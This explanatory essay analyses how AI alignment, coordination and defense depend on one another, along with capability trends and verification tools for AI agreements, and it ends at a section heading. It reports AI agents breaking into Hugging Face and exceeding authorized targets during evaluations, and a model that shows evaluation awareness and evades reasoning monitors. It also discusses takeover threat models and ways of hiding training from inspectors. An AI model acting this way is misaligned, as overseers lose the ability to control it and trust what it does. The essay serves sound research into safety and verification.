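# How technical alignment, coordination and defense depend on one another in AI strategy

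## Alignment, coordination and defense as candidate bottlenecks

People who plan for very capable AI mostly name three problems that could keep its arrival from going well: making the systems do what people intend (alignment), getting companies and states to hold back (coordination), and making society hard to harm (defense). Each seems to depend on another. Suppose that several governments want a treaty that caps how capable new AI systems may become. They will not sign unless inspectors can tell whether another country's data center is training a forbidden system, and the inspectors lack the tools for this. Researchers need time to develop those tools, and companies keep building stronger systems in the meantime. The researchers therefore need somebody to slow the companies down, and the obvious way to slow them all at once is a treaty.

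People inside the industry describe much the same circle. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", where the frontier means the most capable systems of the day. The letter said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). The signatories want such tools so that they have the option to buy time to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight, according to a passage reproduced on Reece's blog (2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they asked only for US government support of an international effort to build these tools, not for a stop or a pause. A company that slowed down by itself would mostly lose ground. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma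 as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to the textbook case in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back.

### The three routes

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check its work. It should prevent loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and take power away from people. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Technical Governance Team at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats loss of control as the default result of building systems far smarter than people, and human extinction as the likely outcome. Milder versions of this concern involve only a system that oversteps its instructions.

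A test that OpenAI built in 2026 addresses the milder version. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while being evaluated for hacking skill. OpenAI then wrote an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI produced these figures on its own test, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. That doubt remains with the next version. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the system card, the safety document that OpenAI published with the model, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was under evaluation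 than GPT-6 Astra had, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The hard part of the definition is the clause about work that nobody can check.

Coordination means agreement among companies or states to limit, pace or share information about AI development. Pacing, which is milder than stopping, means limiting how fast the most capable systems improve. Coordination most directly addresses the danger of war between great powers over AI, but MIRI's team also lists racing among the things that make every other danger worse, because a developer in a race has less room to be cautious, do alignment research or notice signs of trouble.

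The main attempt at coordination in 2026 came in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Supporting the call falls well short of an agreement. Anthropic did commit to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but this is a form of information sharing and does not limit anyone's development.

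Defense covers measures that make the world harder to harm with AI, such as secure software, disease surveillance and protected infrastructure. It mainly targets misuse, such as malicious or careless people using AI to break into networks or make a biological weapon. Much of it would also help against an AI system that caused harm on its own.

In 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed the hardest hacking test of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI had spent five months building the test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median run of about 15 hours at a cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI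 tested the OpenAI models without the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks, so the result measures the model's skill rather than what an ordinary customer could do with it. In response, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned businesses to take legacy systems offline, treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and reassess their resilience, meaning their ability to absorb a harmful event and recover. Its deputy chief technology officer conceded that the advice wasn't new but said the urgency was.

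The harms do not fit neatly under the three headings. Besides loss of control, misuse and war, MIRI's team lists lock-in, where the world gets stuck with something like a stable global dictatorship. Aligned AI in the hands of a would-be dictator would make lock-in easier, and so might a treaty body with sweeping powers. Even under the internationally agreed halt it favors, the team rates the risk of bad lock-in as medium, compared with low for the other three.

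### Bottlenecks and theories of victory

A bottleneck is the part of a process that limits the output of the whole. If one machine on a production line handles ten parts an hour and every other machine handles fifty, the line turns out ten, and spending money on the faster machines doesn't raise output. Calling alignment the bottleneck therefore means that until alignment improves, more progress on treaties or disease surveillance will do little for the outcome. This can be true one year and false the next, because once alignment improves enough, something else becomes the bottleneck. Unlike the stations on a production line, though, alignment, coordination and defense may have no fixed order, because they depend on one another.

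A theory of victory is an account of how the transition to advanced AI ends well. The phrase comes from military planning. A complete theory describes an end state and a believable path to it. Early in the nuclear age, people proposed several for nuclear weapons. Albert Einstein argued for world government, and Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States use its brief monopoly on the bomb to impose disarmament on everyone else, by war if necessary. The world ended up with mutual deterrence instead, which is a weak form of victory because it has to keep working every year.

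For AI, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, speak of "strategic visions" and set out nine. The visions differ in how far governments involve themselves, how centralized AI development becomes and how the great powers deal with one another, and the report judges each by its feasibility and its effect on three risks: takeover by misaligned systems, war, and the concentration of power in a small group. MIRI's team works with four scenarios:

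- In Off Switch and Halt, states first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand, and later use them.
- In a US National Project, the US government races to build advanced AI and establish unilateral control over its development worldwide.
- Light-Touch continues roughly the present arrangement, with private companies developing AI under limited regulation.
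- Under Threat of Sabotage, countries hold AI progress down by threatening to interfere with one another's projects.

Which of the three routes looks like the bottleneck depends a good deal on which of these stories one assumes. In a halt, political will and the ability to monitor computing hardware are scarce, while alignment researchers can take as long as they need. A national project has to stay ahead of other countries without building a misaligned system, and it presumably has to solve alignment before its lead runs out, so alignment becomes the urgent problem. Some measures matter in nearly every story. Delaney and colleagues find that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost all of their visions, whereas a larger American lead over China is much less desirable in visions meant to preserve a balance of power.

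One argument for putting alignment first is that a system that does not do what its makers intend is dangerous no matter who builds it or what treaty covers it. Trustworthy systems might also do much of the work of developing inspection tools and defenses.

The argument for putting coordination first is that alignment may take a long time, and developers in a race have little time to spare. MIRI's team, which takes this position, thinks that justified confidence in advanced AI could require decades of research, and therefore wants the means to halt development to be in place beforehand.

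Defense appeals to people who expect hostile or careless actors to gain dangerous capabilities regardless of what the leading developers agree to. Secure software and disease surveillance protect people even if alignment fails or a treaty collapses, and a country can start work on them without a rival's consent.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The strongest systems now match or beat specialists at some work whose results a computer can check, as in the Zero Energy runs and in mathematics. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI #196*, a roundup from late November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. It was originally 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic has since used Claude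 to shorten it to 76,000. This is a commentator's report, though a machine-checked proof is easier to confirm than most announcements.

The usual measure of the speed of AI progress is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and then ran AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, however long the model takes.

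In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole series and about every 131 days among models from 2023 onward. It also warned that its suite had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not do. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.6-fold if it doubles every 196 days.

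These numbers call for caution because human times in the new suite are mostly estimates and the trend is clearest on tasks with a checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design AI evaluations, and that the METR staff who scored them found none useful. The models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. The suite has too few judgment tasks for anyone to say much about how fast performance on them will improve.

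Results on ordinary office work are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from her employer, the research organization Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capability.

Naam makes the sharpest criticism of the time horizon in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the models' favor, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's older chart at the same success rate are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's older task times reflect a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the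 particular field might be as much as ten times faster. That would still leave a gap of three or four times.

AI systems also do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the success rate of agents working on their own inside the company rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI says people remain central to the process. Its researchers have moved toward safety and alignment, where documented working time grew 77% from January to September.

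METR had 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reproduces the main findings. Benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, chiefly as an assistant to human researchers.

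Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 once models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR saw no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would hold back further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this because its view of the possible limits had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

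## What it means for one bottleneck to depend on another

The faster AI systems improve, the more it matters whether alignment, coordination and defense have to wait for one another. When people say that one of these, A, "needs" another, B, they can be making claims of very different strength. We can tell these claims apart by asking what would happen to A without any B.

### Four meanings of "needs"

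In some cases A is impossible without B, which makes B a strict precondition of A. A surgeon, for example, cannot transplant a kidney until somebody supplies one. People who plan for advanced AI disagree about whether alignment is a strict precondition of every plan that relies on AI help. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith urges developers to use AI systems to work on alignment, defense and coordination without waiting for a breakthrough in alignment. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself.) Leahy and colleagues (2024), whom Carlsmith quotes, call this kind of plan an "ordering error" because they think people must solve alignment before they can use AI systems safely and effectively.

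More often, A is possible without B but slower, more expensive or less reliable. B is then a helping input, as a sharp knife is for chopping onions. Amodei treats verification this way when he writes about AI companies. He wants each leading company to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so that they can check whether it follows its stated practices. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes that voluntary standard-setting among companies will "go better" with such evaluators in place, which implies that companies could begin without them. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, explaining the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, makes the stronger claim that collective pacing would require a way for companies and countries to verify that all the others were keeping to the agreement.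 The claims differ partly because a few companies under the same laws can start on trust more easily than rival states can.

B can also lower the level that A has to reach. A child needs to swim well in a lake but not in a pool half a meter deep. Defense can do this for alignment. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI systems are strong enough to help a great deal with safety but cannot take power from humanity because people have blocked the routes. Within that range, a system with somewhat bad motives can cause trouble, perhaps a lot of it. Beyond it, people depend on the system choosing not to take over, so its motives have to be far more reliable. Carlsmith notes that better countermeasures widen the range.

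Finally, B may determine whether anyone takes up the work, even if it contributes nothing to the work. Someone in a city with good buses may not bother learning to drive until they get a job offer in a village that has none. Similarly, whether a country holds back on AI may depend on what it expects the other side to do. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, imagines two countries that could each race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country gets there first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A government that expects its rival to rush has a good argument for rushing too, but if it expects the rival to wait, rushing would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may not be worth that.

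Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, holding back can be the better choice here if the other side also holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Inspection helps because it lets a government believe that the other side is waiting. Carlsmith adds that the argument fails for a government that thinks the danger is imaginary, which will rush anyway.

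Whether A requires B or only benefits from it can depend on how much of A people want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger, which would make a slowdown a great help. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably required. He takes Amodei to believe that a slowdown inside the United States could be enough, though he admits that Amodei does not say so explicitly. Whether Lifland is right depends mainly on how many years alignment research will take. If he is, an agreement with China is close to a strict precondition of very safe AI, though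 a more modest reduction in risk might be possible without one.

### The six dependencies

Three routes give six possible dependencies, because each route can lean on either of the other two.

| Dependency | What the first route gets from the second | Usual form of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment on coordination | Time to find and fix problems before stronger systems arrive | Helping input, perhaps strict for very low risk |
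| Alignment on defense | Fewer ways for a misbehaving system to do serious damage | Lowers the level required |
| Coordination on alignment | Trustworthy AI that can help design inspection tools and workable deals | Helping input |
| Coordination on defense | Protection against model theft, so that slowing down does not hand the lead to a thief | Reason to hold back |
| Defense on alignment | AI that finds and repairs weaknesses without adding its own | Strict where nobody can check the work |
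| Defense on coordination | Time to harden society before new capabilities spread | Helping input |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the claim in the last row after his company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios reports that he told a podcast the world may have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels". Amodei raises the claim about theft in his proposals, which pair a slowdown with stronger protection against model theft and tighter limits on chip sales to China.

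Verification has no row of its own because it does not belong wholly to any one route. Inspectors need tamper-proof hardware and data centers, which are security work and so fall under defense. They may also need to tell how dangerous a given system is, which overlaps with alignment. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) observes that making systems safe and understanding when they are safe are closely tied.

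The table also leaves out cases in which progress on one route hinders another. Countries might limit their AI development because rivals could cripple their projects with cyberattacks. Better cyber defense would weaken that threat, as Carlsmith notes, and so weaken any restraint that depends on it. Restraint can also hinder alignment. A ban on nearly all AI development would give alignment researchers more time, but it would stop some of their research and leave them without more capable AI systems to help. Carlsmith counts this among the trickiest problems in designing a slowdown.

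### Why a circle has no first step, and how it can open

A list of tasks has a workable order when each task can come after everything it strictly needs. Socks and trousers both go on before shoes, for example, but either can go on first. Now suppose that alignment strictly needs coordination, coordination strictly needs defense, and defense strictly needs alignment. Then alignment must come before defense, defense before coordination, and coordination before alignment, so no order works. Anyone who proposes a strict order of priorities therefore has to deny at least one of these dependencies or argue that it is helpful but not strictly necessary.

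The contradiction arises partly because "alignment" can mean either today's rough methods or methods that would work for systems far smarter than people. The complaint that applicants need experience to get a job and a job to get experience has the same flaw, because "experience" can mean a little or a lot. People do start careers, for example by taking a summer job that requires almost no experience and provides enough for a slightly better job.

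Goals in AI strategy can be divided by date in the same way. For example, engineers might have crude inspection tools in the first year that are good enough for a modest agreement in the second, perhaps one that covers only the largest training runs. The agreement brings inspectors money and access, so they have better tools by the third year, and those tools support a stronger agreement in the fourth. Each set of tools and each agreement depends only on earlier ones, so the dependence is not circular. Amodei's three steps have roughly this form. Evaluators first work inside the companies, then companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and then democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

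Dating the goals does not guarantee that each step leads to the next. The crude tools must be good enough for the first agreement, and that agreement must be strong enough to produce better tools. Carlsmith points out that early restraint may make later restraint easier, because governments and companies gain practice at coordinating, build some of the infrastructure and get used to the idea. He also considers the opposite possibility, that political will for restraint is limited and people should save it for when AI can make the best use of the time gained. He does not think either argument is decisive. He suggests that AI systems may become useful for coordination before they are capable enough to help with alignment research.

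In a real deadlock, by contrast, even the lowest level of each goal depends on the other. Suppose there are two locked boxes, each containing the only key to the other. A box can't be partly unlocked, so splitting the job into stages doesn't help, and the owner has to break one open. The AI equivalent would be a world in which no government signs even the mildest agreement without reliable inspection, and no company lets anyone develop or test inspection tools on its systems until an agreement requires it. A circular dependence is not a deadlock if people can reach some first level with what they already have, and can reach the next level from there.

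Some people believe that alignment is close to a deadlock. Carlsmith describes one view on which AI labor is unhelpful or unsafe until people have made radical progress on alignment, and people with ordinary human abilities are not capable of making that progress. Carlsmith attributes roughly this view to MIRI's leadership as of early 2024. They propose a long global pause during which researchers find ways to enhance human intelligence, and the enhanced people then work on alignment. This plan doesn't need AI help to solve alignment, but it depends very heavily on coordination.

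### A worked example with two goals

Progress on each of two bottlenecks can help with the other. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of alignment yields 0.6 units of restraint, perhaps because trustworthy AI helps to build inspection tools, and that each unit of restraint yields 0.5 units of alignment, because researchers get more time. Nobody has measured these rates, and there is no established unit of alignment.

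Start with a push of 10 on alignment. It yields 6 units of restraint, which yield 3 more of alignment, which yield 1.8 more of restraint, and so on in ever smaller amounts. If A is total alignment and R is total restraint, the process settles where both of these hold:

A = 10 + 0.5R and R = 0.6A

Substituting R = 0.6A into A = 10 + 0.5R gives A = 10 + 0.3A, so alignment settles at 10 / 0.7, or about 14.3 units. Restraint settles at 0.6 times that, or about 8.6. The same push on restraint instead gives R = 10 + 0.6A and A = 0.5R, so restraint settles at about 14.3 units and alignment at about 7.1.

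| Push of 10 on | Final alignment | Final restraint | Reaches 14 alignment and 8 restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 14.3 | 8.6 | Yes |
| Restraint | 7.1 | 14.3 | No |

The loop amplifies a push on alignment and a push on restraint by the same factor, but where the effort goes still matters. If a good outcome takes 14 units of alignment and 8 of restraint, putting all 10 units of effort into alignment succeeds and putting them all into restraint fails. Splitting the effort works only if at least 9.6 units go to alignment. If the outcome instead takes 7 units of alignment and 14 of restraint, only the push on restraint succeeds.

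The comparison assumes that a unit of push takes the same effort on either side. Meeting the original requirement would take a push of 19.6 on restraint alone, or 9.8 on alignment alone. Restraint would therefore be the easier place to start if a unit of it took less than half as much effort as a unit of alignment. Somebody who thinks alignment research is slow and governments are nearly ready to act could accept the arithmetic and still begin with a treaty.

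Timing also matters, because effects take time to travel around the loop. Suppose each trip, from alignment to restraint and back, takes a year. Alignment then stands at 13 after one year and 13.9 after two, and reaches about 14.2 only after three. If the dangerous systems arrive in two years, the push on alignment narrowly fails, though it would have succeeded with more time.

The strength of the loop depends on the product of the two rates, here 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Measuring alignment in different units would change both rates but not their product. The loop multiplies the first push by 1 / (1 − product), which is about 1.4 here, 2 when the product is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. When the product reaches 1, the formula divides by zero and the levels never settle. With rates of 1.25 and 0.8, for example, 10 units of alignment yield 12.5 of restraint, which yield 10 more of alignment, so alignment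 rises to 20, 30, 40 and so on without limit. Above 1, each trip around the loop adds more than the last. At 1 or above, any push on either goal, however small, would eventually meet any requirement, and the starting point would affect only how long it took.

Real rates would not stay constant like that. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and a government that has agreed to one limit may refuse the next. The requirements may also rise, so a target of 14 units of alignment this year might be 20 the next. Carlsmith describes one loop in which safe AI helps with safety and another in which AI speeds up the development of stronger AI. The first has to outpace the second or restrain it.

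### Complements and substitutes

The example tracks how much progress on one goal produces progress on another. The value of one goal can also depend on whether another is in place, which economists describe using the concept of complements. Following Francis Edgeworth, Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, call activities complements if doing more of some of them increases the returns to doing more of the others. For two activities, this means that the gain from adding one is at least as large when the other is present as when it is absent.

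Invented values can illustrate how an agreement to limit AI and the tools to inspect it depend on each other. Having neither is worth 0. Inspection tools alone are worth −1, since they cost money and nobody uses them. An agreement alone is worth −2, because honest parties lose ground to cheats. Both together are worth 10. Adding the tools therefore loses 1 without an agreement and gains 12 with one, a difference of 13. Adding the agreement loses 2 without the tools and gains 11 with them, also a difference of 13. This symmetry holds for complements in general, as Milgrom and Roberts stress. How much one goal produces of another need not be symmetrical, as the earlier worked example showed.

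Complements can make gradual change hard. In the invented case, each step alone makes things worse, and only the two together make them better. Milgrom and Roberts used this logic to explain why companies and countries that copied single features of Japanese business often had poor results, while some that adopted many features at about the same time did well. They add that piecemeal reform may lower performance at first, and the people in charge may then abandon it. A sequence of dated levels in an AI agreement therefore works best if each level is worth having by itself. Embedded evaluators, for example, might be useful to a company even if no wider agreement followed.

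*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) contains a good example of complements, although it doesn't use the term. In the essay, the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back when something looks wrong. An instrument that reveals a problem is of little use if the developer will release the model regardless, and a willingness to hold models back is less useful if the developer can't tell which ones to hold.

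Alignment and defense can instead be substitutes, in the economist's sense that having more of one makes more of the other less valuable. Carlsmith counts both hardening the world against rogue AI and better control of an AI system's motives as safety progress, because both extend the range of systems that a developer can build safely. Suppose that a system has a 10% chance of attempting something catastrophic and that nothing would stop it. Halving that chance removes 5 percentage points of risk. If defenses would stop nine attempts in ten, the risk starts at 1%, and halving the chance of an attempt removes only half a percentage point. Most of the other dependencies call for progress on both sides, but here a country can partly make up for weak alignment with stronger defense, provided that its defenses do not depend on the AI systems whose alignment is in doubt.

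## Verification tools that agreements on AI would need

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out on July 28, 2026. Its website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), at one point listed 1,171 employees of AI companies as signatories, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, later gave a total of over 1,300. Many of them run the research that the letter is about. They include Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

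More than 1,200 AI workers asked for tools to pace AI development, not for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they would also want third-party support if the time to slow down ever came (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatories do not agree on what the tools should be. The Decoder collected some of their personal comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become sprawling. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government steps in.

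Verification means checking, rather than trusting, that a party keeps to an agreement. People can support verification tools without wanting a slowdown in AI development. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, but they still think developing verification technology faster is worth doing now.

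To make an agreement on pacing verifiable, negotiators have to turn it into specific claims that inspectors can test, such as "this building contains 20,000 chips". Some of these claims are much harder to test than others.

| Claim | Main ways to check it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are where their owner says | Inspectors who count them, satellite images, chips that report their location | An inspectorate with the right to enter |
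| No large training run is under way | Power meters, limits on data traffic, activity logs | Trials at real data centers |
| A data center only serves users | Power signatures, network taps, recomputed samples | Devices that both sides trust |
| The running model is the tested one | Digital fingerprints, secure areas on chips | Chips that withstand attacks by a state |
| The model is safe | Evaluations, safety cases | Better evaluation and alignment science |

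### Where the chips are

Developers train and run advanced AI on specialized chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), which they install by the thousand in data centers. Inspectors can find and count these chips more easily than data or algorithms, which can be carried on a memory stick. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, therefore builds its checks on computing mainly around the chips and the hardware connected to them.

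The simplest check requires no new technology. Each country declares its data centers and the chips in them, and foreign inspectors count the chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research compares this to the START nuclear weapons treaty and judges that it could begin almost immediately. Inspectors who visit only declared sites will miss secret ones, so Harack and colleagues also rely on satellite images and intelligence operations, which can reveal large new buildings and power lines.

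Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Using several servers in different places narrows down the area. The weak point is the secret key that the chip uses to prove its identity. An attacker with a state's resources could extract the key, install it in another machine near the server, and move the chip anywhere. MIRI therefore thinks remote tracking needs better tamper-proofing than chips have today.

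Counting chips also requires an organization to do the counting. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses to judge whether countries keep their commitments. It rates a public database of news, company announcements and scientific papers about AI as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. It gives a low rating to a complete inventory of the hardware in each data center, because no central body has the power to demand one, although the IAEA gets such lists for nuclear material.

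Counting only the largest sites may also miss a lot of computing power. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to spread training across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. The best consumer gaming chips are also nearly as capable as specialized AI chips. An agreement can cover small sites and gaming hardware at a much higher cost, or leave them out and accept the gap.

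### Whether a large training run is under way

A chip count does not show what the chips are doing. An agreement might ban training runs above a certain size, because models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, but size is only a rough guide to danger. In the MIRI paper *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart think that an ideal system might instead approve AI development on evidence that it is safe. They work with size limits because they consider the current understanding of AI safety too undeveloped for that.

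Power use during a large training run rises and falls in a regular cycle of about a second. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, which uses a lot of power, then pause to exchange results, which uses less. A data center used to answer users' questions handles many unrelated requests, so its power use fluctuates without a regular cycle.

A meter on the building's power supply might therefore be enough to detect training. But the beat drifts, because every step waits for the slowest chip and chips slow down when they overheat, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency loses the signal. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tracks the drifting frequency with a method borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. Given five minutes of readings taken at least twice a second, the method detected at least 96% of training runs and raised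 a false alarm in 1% of cases without training.

The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding a run. Only one worked, by varying the amount of work in each cycle to an extreme degree. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still detected at least 87% of such runs, with false alarms in one run per thousand. In small-scale training, hiding the run also took 93% to 267% more computing power to reach the same result.

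All the power readings in this study came from a simulation. Readings from real buildings may be noisier, and other computing jobs with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. Inspectors can use the meter to choose which sites to visit, but someone still has to find out on site what caused the signal.

Chips in a large training run have to exchange huge amounts of data, so MIRI suggests, as another check, that an agreement could limit how much data may pass between groups of chips. Developers are getting better at training over slow connections, which would weaken this check over time.

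### Whether a data center only serves users

If an agreement lets companies run existing models for customers but not train new ones, cheating is easier to disguise, because a data center has a good reason to be busy and the same chips can do both kinds of work. A company might train for a few seconds at a time between customers' requests.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. The chip's built-in sensors report similar information, but the operator can fake their readings. Using 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs, a classifier distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not been trained on. It identified training largely by the moment when the chip updates the model. The researchers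 also disguised training in four ways, and a version of the classifier hardened against such tricks detected at least 99% of the training in three of them.

A classifier can still fail against a disguise that its designers did not anticipate. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead tested a detector that learned only what permitted work looks like, with no examples of training, and raised an alarm at anything else. Kimpson hid 188 short bursts of training, some only five seconds long, among ordinary requests. The detector found all of them, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

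The detector's weak point is that inspectors have to record permitted work on the operator's own chips. The detector scores each five-second stretch by how unusual it is, and Kimpson set the alarm level so that 95% of a separate set of permitted stretches scored below it. If the operator secretly trains while inspectors record that set, the training raises the alarm level. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to 340 stretches of permitted work, the detector missed every stretch of one hidden run that shared the chip with ordinary requests.

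This failure is dangerous because inspectors would have had no reason to doubt the detector. It raised no false alarms on permitted work, and it still flagged over 99% of training that nobody had tried to hide. If inspectors had tested it by running ordinary training themselves, it would probably have passed. Kimpson used a single chip and a tiny model, and his operator did not adjust its tricks to the detector.

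Inspectors can instead check the data that go in and out. A full version of this check would combine ideas from MIRI and from Harack and colleagues.

1. Engineers fit a tap, a device that copies passing traffic, to the cables that connect a group of chips to the outside.
2. The tap turns each piece of data into a short fingerprint. The fingerprint does not reveal the data, but the operator cannot later present different data with the same fingerprint.
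3. The operator stores the data and declares which model and program produced each answer.
4. Inspectors pick some of the answers at random. The operator sends the inputs, the program and the model to a neutral data center, which both sides have built and inspected and from which neither can copy the data.
5. Computers there compare the fingerprints, rerun the work and report only whether the answers match.

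Inspectors can check millions of declared answers by rerunning a random sample. If 1% of the answers are false and inspectors rerun 300, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%.

A matching answer in this check shows that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. A company could answer every request honestly and still use the chips' spare time to train an undeclared model. Power monitors help to close this gap, as does forcing the chips to wipe their memory, which leaves no room for a hidden model.

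Taps and fingerprints are familiar technology, but nobody knows how hard or expensive it would be to install them throughout the industry. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 conference paper, gives a schematic design for a device that would record all of a cluster's traffic. The device would still have to be built, and American and Chinese engineers would both have to agree to install it.

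### Whether the running model is the tested one

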